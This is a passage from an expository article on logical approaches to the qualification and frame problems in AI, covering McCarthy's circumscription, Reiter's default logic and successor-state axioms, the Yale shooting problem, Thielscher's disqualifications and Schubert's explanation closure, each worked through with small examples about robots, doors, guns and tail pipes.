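| Wedged(*front*) | Ab(*front*) | Opens(*front*) |
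|---|---|---|
| false | false | true |
| false | true | true |
| false | true | false |
| true | true | false |

The door stays shut in two of the models, so the theory does not entail that it opens. Whether minimising Ab helps depends on which other predicates may vary in the process.

Suppose first that everything except Ab stays fixed. The program then compares only interpretations that agree about whether the door is wedged and whether it opens. It eliminates the second line, because the first line matches it on both counts and has no abnormality. The third line remains, because no other line has an unwedged door that stays shut, so the robot still cannot conclude that the door opens. Brewka and colleagues describe the same failure for the rule that professors normally teach, and TU Dresden shows it with a bird that is abnormal and doesn't fly.

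If Opens can vary as well, the program can compare the third line with the first and eliminate the third, because the first has less abnormality. The remaining lines describe a normal door that opens and a wedged door that stays shut. The robot can conclude that the door opens if it is not wedged, but it has to establish that there is no wedge, which is the kind of check that circumscription was supposed to make unnecessary.

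If Wedged may vary too, the first line is also preferred to the fourth and is the only one left. The robot concludes that the door opens and that there is no wedge. If someone then adds the fact Wedged(*front*), without rewriting any rules, only the fourth line makes the theory true, and the robot concludes that the door stays shut.

McCarthy compared this choice to a minimisation problem in calculus, in which some quantities may vary and others are fixed parameters. In his bird example, things normally don't fly, birds normally do and ostriches normally don't. If the program keeps "bird" and "ostrich" fixed and lets "flies" vary, it concludes that the things that fly are exactly the birds that are not ostriches. If "ostrich" may also vary, it can conclude that there are no ostriches unless the facts mention one, since every ostrich is an abnormal bird. McCarthy listed this among the unwanted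 conclusions of his method. But the robot relies on the same step to get through the door when it concludes that there is no wedge because nobody has reported one.

McCarthy had hoped that a program could always minimise Ab and let every other predicate vary, so that nobody would have to make this choice for each problem. This failed in a small theory about a canary called Tweety. Tweety could be either an abnormal thing, because it flies, or an abnormal canary, because it doesn't, and minimising Ab did not decide between the two. McCarthy proposed giving some abnormalities priority over others, but he had no general method for setting the priorities.

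At the time, no reasoning program used circumscription. McCarthy checked a version of the bird example in 21 steps with EKL, an interactive proof checker. EKL could not perform circumscription, so he entered the result of the circumscription as an assumption. He also had to supply the definitions of "abnormal" and "flies" that made the proof work.

### Default logic

Reiter developed a different approach at about the same time. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, a technical report published as a paper in 1980, treats default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn. A default is a special rule of inference. The one for the robot's door is

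Unlocked(x) : Opens(x) / Opens(x)

If x is unlocked, and the robot's beliefs are consistent with x opening, the robot may conclude that x opens. The beliefs used in this consistency test must include those that the defaults themselves produce, so Reiter defined an acceptable set of beliefs, called an extension, as follows. We guess a set of beliefs and use it to decide which defaults pass the test. The set is an extension if the known facts and those defaults yield exactly that set. The test for stable models in logic programming follows the same pattern.

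Some default theories have several extensions. In an example from Brewka and colleagues, professors normally teach, department chairs normally don't, and Professor Jones is both, so she teaches in one extension but not in the other. A cautious reasoner accepts only what is true in every extension, while a bolder one picks one extension and reasons from it. Other theories have no extension at all, such as one whose only default is "if it is consistent that p is false, conclude p".

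McCarthy applied circumscription to a similar conflict, using the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, circumscription implies that Nixon is abnormal either as a Quaker or as a Republican, but it does not determine whether he is a pacifist.

Circumscription and default logic also differ in what they can express. McCarthy considered a default that a block is not on another block unless someone has recorded that it is. This default lets a program conclude of each individual block that it is not on A, but not that there are no blocks on A. Circumscription can give the general conclusion. Default logic, however, can express a rule that takes effect because something is possible. For example, it is unsafe to cross the tracks if a train may be on them, but a traveller who hopes to catch that train should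 not conclude that it is already there. McCarthy conceded that circumscription doesn't deal with possibility directly and might not handle this case entirely satisfactorily.

### Why not use probabilities?

McCarthy doubted that the puzzle's situation, with its cannibals and their stipulated habits, has a probability at all. If it doesn't, it is hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given that situation, and hard to justify the obvious alternative of dismissing the bridge and the sea monster as improbable.

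He put more weight on his point that people settle on the normal reading before they think of the monster, so it is usually missing from their sample space, the set of possible outcomes to which they assign probabilities. Even someone who knew every relevant probability would therefore need a way to get from the stated facts to the normal situation.

In the 1985 draft, McCarthy added that circumscription needs no fixed space of possibilities, because a newly discovered case does not require changing the existing axioms. He did not object to using probabilities where the numbers were available. He also acknowledged that circumscription does not weigh evidence and that it suits cases where the information permits a snap decision.

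This is a good argument that probabilities are not enough, but it doesn't show that circumscription yields the right set of possibilities. Someone could instead assign some probability to "something else goes wrong", perhaps based on how often past crossings have failed. That would not identify the sea monster, but it would keep the chance of failure above zero. A program that circumscribes obstacles acts as if that chance were zero until it learns of a particular one.

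### Does circumscription solve the qualification problem?

In 1977 McCarthy called circumscription only a candidate for solving the qualification problem. He wrote that its conclusions were "just conjectures" that sometimes introduced inconsistency, and that when such a conjecture is plausible was "completely unstudied". In 1980 he wrote that its conclusions are correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account.

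McCarthy also distinguished puzzles from real situations. By convention, nothing is relevant to a puzzle beyond what its wording and common knowledge imply, so circumscription can serve as a rule of inference. If six real people faced the same problem at a real river, a sensible bystander would treat the result as a hypothesis, because nobody there has agreed to mention problems such as a leak in the boat. In McCarthy's later example, a convention does assign that responsibility. A customer orders a birdcage, and the builder leaves off the top. The customer need not pay, because anyone whose bird cannot fly is expected to say so. The convention works even if most caged birds cannot fly, because it determines who is responsible for mentioning it.

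Doyle identified the assumption behind the boat example as "if something was wrong, we would know about it". How reasonable this is depends on the reasoner's sources of information. The schema does not distinguish between a robot with a camera pointed at the foot of the door and one that relies on reports from staff who may not have looked, although the assumption suits the first robot better.

Circumscription deals with part of the problem. The robot no longer has to prove that every listed obstacle is absent, and a programmer can add an obstacle without rewriting the rule about doors. But someone still has to connect the obstacle to the rule. If no sentence links sofas to abnormal doors, a robot that learns there is a sofa behind the door will still conclude that the door opens.

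More than twenty years later, McCarthy's short note *Overcoming Unexpected Obstacles* (2001) described a traveller who plans to fly from Glasgow to Moscow via London. Circumscription leads to the conclusion that the plan works. When McCarthy added the fact that the traveller loses the ticket in London, without changing any earlier facts, this conclusion no longer followed, but the program could show that a plan that included buying another ticket would succeed. The loss was unexpected only in a limited sense, because the theory already contained a rule that flying requires a ticket and another for what happens when someone loses one.

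In the same note, McCarthy considers conditions that nobody would want to list, such as that the traveller is wearing clothes, can walk and speaks English. He tried covering them all with one abnormality predicate and concluded that this "doesn't work well enough". The program still had to mention each condition to minimise violations of it. And a lame traveller who needed a wheelchair counted as abnormal, so the program could no longer use "not abnormal" to set the other conditions aside. McCarthy suggested remedies for both difficulties but did not work out the details. He described the whole note as tentative because someone had told him that his version of the underlying formalism was incorrect and he had not yet repaired it.

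## Why minimising abnormality can predict the wrong thing

McCarthy proposed minimising abnormality for the frame problem too, so that a program would assume facts stay true unless something abnormal happens. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on a simple story and found that the logic could not predict its ending. The same fault affects predictions about whether an action will succeed.

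### Load, wait, shoot

In the story, somebody loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots a person with it. Researchers call this the Yale shooting problem, after the university where Hanks and McDermott worked. Their theory has four axioms:

- The person is alive at the start.
- After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
- If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the person is dead afterwards, and the shot is abnormal with respect to the person's being alive.
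- A fact that is true before an event is still true after it, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

No axiom mentions anything abnormal about waiting, so the gun should stay loaded and the person should die.

The axioms cannot all be true without at least one abnormality. If the gun stays loaded during the wait, the shot is abnormal because it ends the person's life. If the shot is not abnormal, the gun must have become unloaded during the wait, which is also abnormal. This gives two minimal interpretations.

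| | The person dies | The gun unloads itself |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | alive | alive |
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| Only abnormality | the shot ends the person's life | the wait unloads the gun |

Neither interpretation's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so circumscription does not prefer either one. It supports only conclusions true in both. The program can conclude that the person is alive until the shot, but not whether the person is alive or dead afterwards.

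Default logic has the same problem, and so does a nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had helped to develop. This was surprising, because conflicts in default logic usually come from two rules with opposite conclusions, like the rules about Quakers and Republicans. The shooting theory has a single default, that things are not abnormal, but applying it at one time can prevent applying it at another. A program that assumes normality wherever it can will conclude that the person dies if it works forwards from the start, but that the gun became unloaded if it works backwards from the end.

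Hanks and McDermott concluded that the program should prefer interpretations in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. Published versions of circumscription could not express this preference, because they compare sets of abnormalities and ignore when they happen. Vladimir Lifschitz was working on a version that could, but Hanks and McDermott doubted that it would help much. Someone would still have to find the right preference for each kind of problem and justify it on other grounds, so "the real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion". Even their preference suited only a simple notion of persistence. If several years passed between the wait and the shot, they noted, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded.

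### The potato and the glue

In *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (1996), Thielscher built a similar example from McCarthy's potato. Someone tries to put a potato in a car's tail pipe and then to start the engine. Thielscher calls an action "disqualified" if an unlikely obstacle makes it impossible. A potato that is too heavy disqualifies putting it in the pipe, and a clogged pipe disqualifies starting the engine. Since nobody has mentioned anything unusual, we expect the potato to go in and the engine to fail to start. But the example again has two minimal interpretations.

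| | The potato goes in | The potato does not go in |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the potato in the pipe | works | disqualified |
| Tail pipe afterwards | clogged | clear |
| Starting the engine | disqualified | works |

The two actions cannot both work, because a potato in the pipe stops the engine from starting. Each interpretation has one disqualified action, so even counting disqualifications would produce a tie. The potato explains why the engine does not start, but nothing explains why the potato would not go in. Minimising all abnormalities together ignores what caused them.

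The consequences can be worse than one missing prediction. In the later paper *The Qualification Problem*, Thielscher credits Lifschitz with discovering this defect in 1987 and illustrates it with a robot that has some glue. The robot can move a block onto another block, or it can glue the block to the table, which makes the block immovable and so leads to an abnormality. An interpretation in which the robot's gripper is broken at the start avoids this abnormality, since the robot then cannot glue anything. This interpretation is also minimal, and in it the robot cannot move the block either.

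The robot therefore cannot conclude that it can move the block, even if it does not intend to use the glue. The theory describes what would happen if the robot used it, and the minimisation covers these hypothetical situations too. Thielscher points out that every action is impossible in at least one minimal interpretation, so the robot cannot conclude that it can perform any action.

### Assuming normality only at the start

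Thielscher's repair is to treat "this action is disqualified" as a fluent, so that it can change over time like any other fact about the world. For each action *a* there is a fluent disq(*a*), and the programmer lists the obstacles that make it true. In the potato example, the constraints are

- potato in pipe → clogged
- disq(start) ↔ clogged
- disq(put potato) ↔ heavy

A constraint does not specify which fact causes the other, so the programmer adds causal relationships. Putting a potato in the pipe clogs it, a clogged pipe causes disq(start), and a heavy potato causes disq(put potato).

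The program then minimises abnormalities in the initial situation only. One interpretation is preferable to another if its initially true abnormal fluents are a proper subset of the other's. After the initial situation, disqualifications follow the ordinary rules for fluents, so they persist unless an action changes them, and an action can cause new ones.

In the preferred interpretation, the potato is not heavy, the pipe is clear and neither action is disqualified initially, so the potato goes in. This breaks the first constraint, so the program applies the first causal relationship and the pipe becomes clogged. That breaks the second constraint, so the program applies the next causal relationship and disq(start) becomes true. All the constraints now hold, and the engine will not start. The interpretation in which the potato stays out requires the potato to be heavy initially, so it is no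 longer minimal. The engine's failure does not count against the expected interpretation because it is an effect of what the person did.

The same constraints help to explain failures. Thielscher extends the list for the engine to

disq(start) ↔ clogged ∨ no petrol ∨ low battery ∨ engine problem

Suppose the driver knows that the pipe is clear and the tank has petrol, but the engine won't start. There are two preferred interpretations, one with a low battery and one with an engine problem, so the program concludes that one of these is the cause.

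This solves the representation problem, but Thielscher acknowledges that it leaves a computational one. Before a standard reasoning system can assume that disq(start) is false, it must check that this is consistent with the constraints, which means considering every listed obstacle, even a blocked tail pipe that the driver no longer has to check for.

### Miraculous disqualifications and accidents

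Sometimes no listed obstacle can explain a failure. Suppose the engine does not start, the driver waits a moment, and then the engine starts. If waiting changes no fluent, a low battery would still be low afterwards and would still stop the engine from starting. Every other listed obstacle would also persist, so no interpretation fits both observations.

Thielscher calls such a failure a "miraculous disqualification" and attributes it to the agent's incomplete knowledge of the world. Since a miracle can come and go while every fluent stays the same, he adds to each interpretation a set of action sequences whose last action fails miraculously, instead of representing miracles as fluents. In this example the set contains only [start], not [wait, start], so the engine starts after the wait.

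The program minimises miracles first and compares initial abnormalities only between interpretations with the same miracles. Without this priority, if the engine failed to start, one minimal interpretation would have a low battery and no miracle, while another would have a miracle and a good battery. The priority eliminates the second, so the program infers a miracle only when no listed obstacle can explain the failure. It can safely minimise miracles over all times together, because a miracle by definition isn't caused by the agent's earlier actions.

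A robot that drops a block may do better to assume bad luck and try again. In his later paper, Thielscher therefore adds "accidents", failures that do not normally recur. The programmer can rank one accident as more likely than a lasting fault, and a lasting fault as more likely than two accidents with the same block. After dropping the block once, the robot predicts that a second attempt will succeed. If it drops the block again, it concludes that something is wrong with the block, such as a slippery surface.

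### Delaying abnormalities

Yoav Shoham had developed the idea of postponing abnormalities into a logic, which *Chronological ignorance* (1988) presents as a solution to the qualification problem. The program assumes no abnormal circumstances except those it can prove, and it minimises earlier abnormalities before later ones. This gives the right answer for both the gun and the potato, because the program rejects the possibilities that the gun unloaded itself before the shot and that the potato was too heavy before anyone turned the key. Thielscher explains that this works because causes generally come before their effects, so minimising in order of time tends to minimise causes.

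Chronological ignorance can make overly optimistic predictions about nondeterministic actions, which can have more than one outcome. Thielscher's example, suggested by Erik Sandewall, is a car parked in a neighbourhood with a "tail pipe marauder", who may or may not put a potato in the pipe while the driver waits. A program using chronological ignorance cannot prove that there will be a potato, so it assumes that there won't be one and predicts that the engine will start. This is too optimistic because, under the theory, waiting may leave the pipe clogged.

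Under Thielscher's approach, the pipe is clear at the start, but the program does not minimise what happens during the wait. Only some preferred interpretations have a potato in the pipe afterwards, so the program makes no prediction about the engine. Making no prediction is better for an agent that has to rely on the car. Later researchers refined chronological minimisation to deal with such cases, for example by minimising the facts an action might affect instead of the changes that occur.

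Other repairs did not depend on time order. In *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, Lifschitz (1987) kept to simple forms of circumscription but added axioms for the causal connections between actions and changes. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg proposed that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it arose. In *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem*, Kartha (2001) combined solutions to the frame and qualification problems using nested abnormality theories, a formalism based on circumscription.

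### Preconditions that follow from constraints

Ginsberg and Smith derived the obstacles to a move from their constraint that two objects cannot be in the same place. They had also considered listing the obstacles and assuming by default that nothing else disables an action, but found that the list becomes complicated even in a world of blocks. For example, a block at the destination normally disables a move. But if the two blocks are joined like a dumbbell, the block at the destination moves out of the way as the other arrives, so the rule needs an exception. If a third block stands in the dumbbell's path, that exception needs one of its own. With such a list, the programmer has to anticipate the indirect effects of every move, whereas the single constraint covers all three cases.

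Fangzhen Lin and Reiter also derived hidden preconditions from constraints, in 1994. Thielscher argues that such work narrowed the qualification problem because these preconditions are strict, meaning that a plan is correct only if one can prove that they hold. McCarthy's problem was about conditions that an agent should assume without proof. In a crowded room, a block's destination is often occupied, so a robot should check that it is free before planning a move. Blocks are so rarely glued to the table that the robot can ignore the possibility until it has evidence of glue.

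Deriving preconditions from constraints saves the programmer from writing them all down, but the agent must still establish that they hold unless it can assume them by default. This difference is smaller in Ginsberg and Smith's method, because a program with no information about the destination finds no violation and allows the move. Thielscher's own theory derives strict preconditions from constraints and uses defaults for unlikely obstacles.

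### Causes that are not on the list

Thielscher's repair requires a programmer to supply each action's effects, the obstacles that can disqualify it, and the causal relationships between them. Like the sofa behind the robot's door, a rag in the tail pipe makes no difference to the prediction if no rule connects the rag with clogging.

An unlisted cause can also lead to a false explanation. Suppose an anti-theft device has disabled the ignition, but the program lists only a clogged pipe, no petrol, a low battery and an engine problem as obstacles. It predicts that the engine will start. When the engine doesn't, and the driver has ruled out the pipe and the petrol, the program concludes that the battery or the engine is at fault. If the driver finds that both are fine, the program treats the failure as a miracle. A miracle applies to only one sequence of actions, so the program predicts that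 the engine will start after a short wait. When the engine still doesn't start, the program adds a second miracle and predicts success after a longer wait.

Thielscher's later version improves on this by allowing for unspecified outside causes. A robot that fails to move a block can conclude that the block is immovable for some unknown reason and will stay that way. But the programmer still has to list the general ways in which an action can fail, such as an immovable block or a broken gripper. The robot also assumes by default that no outside cause is present, so an unlisted cause doesn't affect its prediction until something goes wrong.

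Tenenberg and Weber, in *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem*, proposed that an agent instead record how often its actions succeed when certain known preconditions hold. If a car has failed to start on ten of the last thousand mornings, the driver can expect it to start about 99% of the time. This estimate is reliable only if the causes of failure, known and unknown, remain about as common as before.

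## Successor-state axioms and complete lists of causes

In Thielscher's approach, the programmer lists what can make an action fail, and the program assumes by default that none of it is present at the start. Other researchers did without defaults. If somebody can list everything that could cause a change, a program can show that nothing on the list happened and so prove in classical logic that the change did not happen. Andrew Haas proposed this for the frame problem in 1987, Lenhart Schubert developed it in 1990, and in 1991 Reiter gave it the form still taught today.

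### Situations and frame axioms

All three worked in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing change that McCarthy introduced in the 1960s. S₀ is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Each fluent has a situation as its last argument, so Holding(B, S₀) means the robot is holding object B at the start. In Sandewall's *NRAC Panel on Ontologies for Actions and Change*, an online discussion from 1997, Reiter complained that many people still misunderstood what a situation is. A situation is a finite sequence of actions, so it is a history rather than the state of the world at one moment. The situations form a tree that starts at S₀ and branches wherever different actions are available.

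An effect axiom states what an action changes, but in classical logic it does not follow that everything else stays the same. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, recounts how McCarthy and Hayes encountered this problem in 1969 with a plan to look up a person's number and telephone them. They wrote plausible axioms for looking up and dialling a number, but could not prove that the plan would work, because no axiom ruled out that looking up the number would make the telephone disappear. They therefore added frame axioms, which state what an action leaves unchanged, in this case that looking up a number does not make the telephone disappear or move the person being called.

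McCarthy and Hayes disliked this solution because *n* actions and *m* fluents may need about *m* × *n* frame axioms. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, doubles that figure, since a fluent may need one axiom for staying true and another for staying false. With 50 actions and 100 fluents, that makes 10,000 axioms. Schubert adds that many frame axioms are false when several agents are acting. For example, a person may well go out while a caller is looking up their number in the phone book.

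### What could have made the robot let go

Haas's idea was to start from the change instead of the action. Suppose a robot can walk about, paint or dye things, pick them up, put them down and drop them, but can do only one of these at a time. If it stops holding an object, it must have put the object down or dropped it:

Holding(x, s) ∧ ¬Holding(x, do(a, s)) → a = putdown(x) ∨ a = drop(x)

Schubert called such statements explanation closure axioms because each gives every possible explanation for one kind of change. He used this one to prove that a robot holding B at the start still holds it after walking from L₀ to L₁. Let S₁ be the situation after the walk.

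1. Assume the opposite, that the robot is not holding B in S₁.
2. It was holding B in S₀, so by the closure axiom the action between the two situations was putdown(B) or drop(B).
3. That action was walk(L₀, L₁), and different action names denote different actions, so it was neither of these.
4. The assumption leads to a contradiction, so the robot is still holding B.

The proof uses no frame axiom for walking. The same closure axiom also covers painting, dyeing and every other action that is not a way of letting go. This saves space because usually only a few actions affect a given fluent, while each action leaves many fluents unchanged.

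*Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite* (Schubert 1994) applied the method to the Yale shooting problem, with a turkey called Fred as the victim. A loaded gun becomes unloaded only if somebody fires it, unloads it or spins the chamber. The record contains a loading and a firing with nothing in between, so the gun is still loaded when Joe pulls the trigger, and Fred dies. There is no second interpretation in which the gun unloads itself. Schubert worked through about a dozen such test problems and needed to go beyond classical logic for only one, a variant of the potato-in-the-tailpipe problem, for which he suggested using probabilities.

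### Reiter's axiom

Reiter found a way to derive the closure axioms from the effect axioms and to merge both into one sentence per fluent. For a fluent F, let γ⁺(a, s) stand for all the conditions under which action a makes F true in situation s, and γ⁻(a, s) for all the conditions under which it makes F false. The successor-state axiom is

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

In words, F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false.

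A textbook chapter by Brachman and Levesque (2003) has effect axioms for things that break. Leaving out the robot's name, they are

- Fragile(x) → Broken(x, do(drop(x), s))
- ¬Broken(x, do(repair(x), s))

The first step is to rewrite them so that they apply to any action a:

- a = drop(x) ∧ Fragile(x) → Broken(x, do(a, s))
- a = repair(x) → ¬Broken(x, do(a, s))

The left-hand sides are γ⁺ and γ⁻. Next comes what Soutchanski calls the causal completeness assumption, that these are the only ways in which the fluent can change. It adds two closure axioms. If an object was not broken before the action and is broken after it, the robot dropped it and it is fragile. If an object was broken before and is not broken after, the robot repaired it. Combining all four sentences gives

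Broken(x, do(a, s)) ↔ (a = drop(x) ∧ Fragile(x)) ∨ (Broken(x, s) ∧ a ≠ repair(x))

The derivation also requires that no action can make a fluent true and false at once. That holds here because dropping and repairing are different actions.

A theory of this kind has one successor-state axiom for each fluent and one precondition axiom for each action. For 50 actions and 100 fluents, that is 150 axioms instead of 10,000, not counting those that keep the names of actions distinct.

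### Turning a question about the future into one about the start

Because the successor-state axiom is an equivalence, a program can replace any instance of the axiom's left-hand side with the corresponding right-hand side. Each replacement removes one action from the question, and repeating this until S₀ is the only situation left is called regression.

Suppose the program must determine whether a vase v is broken after the robot walks across the room and then drops it. Substituting drop(v) for a in the axiom reduces the question to whether v is fragile or was broken after the walk. Walking is neither dropping nor repairing, so a second substitution reduces "v was broken after the walk" to "v was broken at the start". The vase will therefore be broken if and only if it is fragile or was broken at the start, and the program can look for the answer among the initial facts.

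Regression also tests whether a plan can be carried out. In Soutchanski's example, a student can drop a course if and only if he is enrolled in it, and Bill registers for a course, then drops it twice. Regressing the precondition of the second drop gives "false", so the sequence is impossible whatever the student records contain. Reiter and Fiora Pirri proved in 1999 that a sentence about a future situation follows from the whole theory exactly when its regressed form follows from the initial facts and the axioms that keep action names distinct.

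### Where the closure is

These theories contain no rule for jumping to conclusions, but they depend on four assumptions of completeness.

| Assumption | Where it appears | A case it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| No unlisted action changes anything | the successor-state axiom applies to every action a | a cat knocks the vase off a shelf |
| Listed actions have only their listed effects | γ⁺ and γ⁻ are complete | dropping the vase cracks a floor tile |
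| One action happens at a time | do(a, s) has room for one action | the robot drops the vase while walking |
| The listed preconditions are enough | the precondition axiom is an "if and only if" | a sofa blocks the door from the far side |

The last of these bears directly on the qualification problem. Soutchanski's slides, some of which Reiter prepared for his own course, begin with a modest claim: if a robot can move a block to the table, then nothing is on top of the block and it is not on the table already. This is safe, but it never lets a program conclude that a move is possible. The converse does, but it is false if anything else can get in the way. The slides settle the matter by decision. The approach is to "ignore all the 'minor' qualifications" and assume that the axiom states every precondition. With Poss(a, s) for "action a is possible in situation s", the axiom for pushing a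 door might be

Poss(push(x), s) ↔ Unlocked(x, s) ∧ ¬Wedged(x, s)

The sofa is one of the qualifications that this axiom ignores.

Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter write preconditions the same way for software agents in *A Situation Calculus Approach to Modeling and Programming Agents*. Their agent can add an activity to a user's schedule if and only if it is that user's schedule manager and the period is free. This implies that the agent can add the activity even when the calendar server has crashed.

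*Representing Actions and State Constraints in Model-Based Diagnosis* (McIlraith, 1997) cites Reiter for the view that precondition axioms are an attractive solution to the qualification problem. But it defines the problem as identifying the conditions under which an action is possible, and precondition axioms are a good way to record conditions that somebody has already identified. They do not address McCarthy's difficulty, which was that nobody can identify all the conditions.

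### When "if" does not become "only if"

Schubert had a reason to write his closure axioms by hand rather than derive them mechanically from the effect axioms. Suppose that a fragile object breaks if the robot drops it, and that the robot drops a cup without knowing whether it is fragile. Schubert's closure axiom is that if an object breaks, the robot dropped it. The program can conclude neither that the cup breaks nor that it survives, which is right given what it knows. If the program learns that the cup broke during some unidentified action, it can conclude that the robot dropped the cup.

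Reiter's procedure replaces the effect axiom with a stronger one, under which an object breaks if and only if the robot drops it and it is fragile. The effect axiom allowed a sturdy mug to break on a stone floor, but the new axiom rules this out, so a program that finds the mug in pieces will conclude that it was fragile. A program that minimises change, as in circumscription, does worse on the cup. It predicts that the cup survives the fall, because that involves less change, and infers that the cup is not fragile.

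In 1994 Schubert objected directly to Reiter's assumption, using the example of a robot that goes to stand next to things. Going to a window puts the robot next to that window, but it may also put the robot next to a neighbouring window, depending on where its path-planning software stops it. Going to a window is therefore not the only way the robot can come to be next to it. Schubert argued against assuming by default that the robot won't end up next to the neighbouring window, asking readers to imagine that this window has no blinds drawn and that a sniper is waiting across the street.

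Schubert's own axiom makes the weaker claim that the robot comes to be next to an object only if it goes to that object or to something not far from it. The program can then conclude that the robot is not next to a distant door, while leaving open whether it is next to the neighbouring window. Reiter's axioms are more convenient, because regression needs an equivalence, but they require the programmer to know exactly under what conditions each change occurs. Schubert thought this was often unrealistic for complex domains, and even for some simple ones.

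### Insulated worlds

Schubert limited his claims to causally insulated worlds with fully specified actions, free of "booby-trapped boxes and meteor strikes". His closure axiom for location shows why these limits are needed. Under this axiom, an object leaves a place only if the robot walks from there and either is that object or is carrying it. If the robot picks up a box without walking anywhere, the theory therefore entails that nothing anywhere has changed location, which is reasonable for a closed room with one robot but absurd for a city.

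Listing more causes does not always help. Suppose a traveller plans to take a bus and has the fare in his pocket. If the program's list of explanations includes spending as the only way the money could disappear, it can prove that he still has the fare when the bus comes, but the proof relies on a false premise. If the programmer adds loss and theft to the list, the program can no longer prove this, because his waiting does not rule out that somebody robbed him.

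In the 1994 paper, Schubert answered the complaint that closure requires "God-like omniscience". He asked only for practical certainty, which people often have about a limited place and time. Someone in the room can usually see which objects anybody moved or painted. A person making a plan can also bring about closure by working alone or keeping others from interfering. This is a sensible defence, but it makes the proof depend on what somebody did to prevent interference, and the axioms contain no evidence of that.

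Schubert recommended using probabilities in less orderly settings. A penny on the pavement is much more likely to be there the next day than a dollar bill, and people know this partly because they know who walks past and what passersby pick up. A program given such knowledge predicts that McCarthy and Hayes's telephone will stay where it is because telephones rarely move, whereas a nonmonotonic program predicts this only because it has no information to the contrary.

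### Monotonic logic and revisable axioms

All the reasoning here is classical and therefore monotonic. Standard theorem provers can carry it out, and the closure is written in sentences that anyone can read and dispute. The drawback is that observing a conclusion to be false makes the theory inconsistent. Suppose a cat breaks an intact vase while the robot walks across the room. The theory entails that the vase stays intact during the walk, so adding the observation that it is broken produces a contradiction, as the wedge did with the robot's original rule about doors.

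The programmer has to replace the axiom for Broken with one that includes the cat, much as Clark's completion replaces a definition when a program gains a rule. A nonmonotonic logic retracts conclusions by itself, but here a person or a separate belief-revision program has to edit the axioms. Schubert accepted this. He would revise his effect axiom if the wall he painted blue dried green, and he would revise his record of what happened if a prankster came out of the closet and repainted it red.

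He also pointed out that closure axioms are not the only fallible axioms. Critics objected that a richer world would require longer lists of causes, but it would also require longer effect axioms, because painting something can fail if the paint has dried out or the brush is the wrong size. Researchers on the Yale shooting problem had relied for years on the axiom that firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him, mostly without justifying the simplification.

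### Indirect effects and outside events

Reiter subtitled his 1991 paper "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)". Soutchanski explains that "Sometimes" is there because the method covers only simple actions that happen one at a time, have definite outcomes and take no time, with no constraints that produce hidden indirect effects. Later work relaxed most of these restrictions, usually by extending the lists of causes.

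McIlraith dealt with indirect effects in a model of a power plant's water supply. One constraint states that if the power supply and the pump are working normally and the pump is on, water enters a pipe called the header. When somebody switches on the pump, the constraint alone permits three outcomes with minimal change. Water may enter the header, the power supply may fail, or the pump may fail. An engineer would expect the water, because the constraint describes what causes it to flow. McIlraith therefore read such constraints in one direction only, from conditions to result, and assumed that together with the effect axioms they covered every direct and indirect way in which a fluent could change. In her successor-state axiom, water is entering the header after an action if and only if one of the following holds:

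- someone is filling the header by hand
- the power supply and pump are normal and the pump is on
- water was entering already and the action did not stop the siphon

Her procedure applies only if the dependencies between fluents contain no loops, and the finished axioms can become extremely long. The list is still closed, so the axiom implies that water enters even if the pipe between the pump and the header is blocked.

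Reasoning about simultaneous actions requires a way to combine them into one. In Schubert's example, a man walks across a room while a robot picks up a box with a ginger cat inside and carries it off. The cat could change colour only if the combined plan included painting or dyeing it. The plan consists of two walks and a pickup, so the cat stays ginger. Proving that the robot's walk succeeds is harder because it also requires showing that the robot and the man do not get in each other's way. Schubert did this by assuming that they keep to separate corridors of space.

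Hayes, who helped develop the situation calculus, argued on Sandewall's panel that it suited a world in which only the robot moves. Reiter replied that a sequence of actions can include those of others, such as a dog called Fido eating the sandwich that the robot was supposed to fetch. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque's *ConGolog, a concurrent programming language based on the situation calculus* presents a language for controlling agents that handles such outside, or exogenous, actions. But someone still has to name Fido's action and state its effects. Brachman and Levesque list "no hidden exogenous actions, no unnamed events" among the limits of the basic calculus.

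An agent may also fail to notice an outside action. Lespérance and colleagues considered agents that assume others may have taken any number of unobserved actions at every step. Such an agent loses whatever it knew about any fluent that others could have changed, until it checks the fluent again or resets it. They expected that this would usually leave agents with too little knowledge to be useful. The approach worked for their meeting scheduler because only a user's own schedule manager could change that user's schedule.

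### The STRIPS assumption

Many planning programs make the same assumptions without stating them as axioms. STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, stores the current state as a set of facts. Each action has a list of preconditions, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. The program makes these additions and deletions and leaves all other facts unchanged, which is known as letting sleeping dogs lie. This is fast because the program does no work on unchanged facts. But STRIPS treats the lists as complete and, unlike Schubert's approach, cannot leave a change undecided. When a robot walks away, a STRIPS-style program typically treats it as no longer next to the objects it was next to before, even if it has only moved along the side of a table.

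Schubert showed that such a program can be logically sound if closure axioms justify its shortcuts. His version uses the axioms to find the facts that an action might have changed, then briefly tries to prove whether each one changed. If it finds no proof either way, it marks the fact as questionable and stops relying on it.

Planners of this kind also assume that only their own actions change the world. *Planning Agents* attributes this to the assumption that the planner's knowledge is complete, because an outside event would be something the planner did not know about. The situation calculus does not require complete knowledge of the initial facts. Soutchanski's student records can state that Sue is enrolled in one of two courses without stating which, and regression still works. Reiter thought planning researchers had escaped the frame problem only by assuming complete information about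 the state of the world. He argued that robots have to act without complete information, since otherwise they would not need sensors.

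## Planning agents that know where their knowledge is complete

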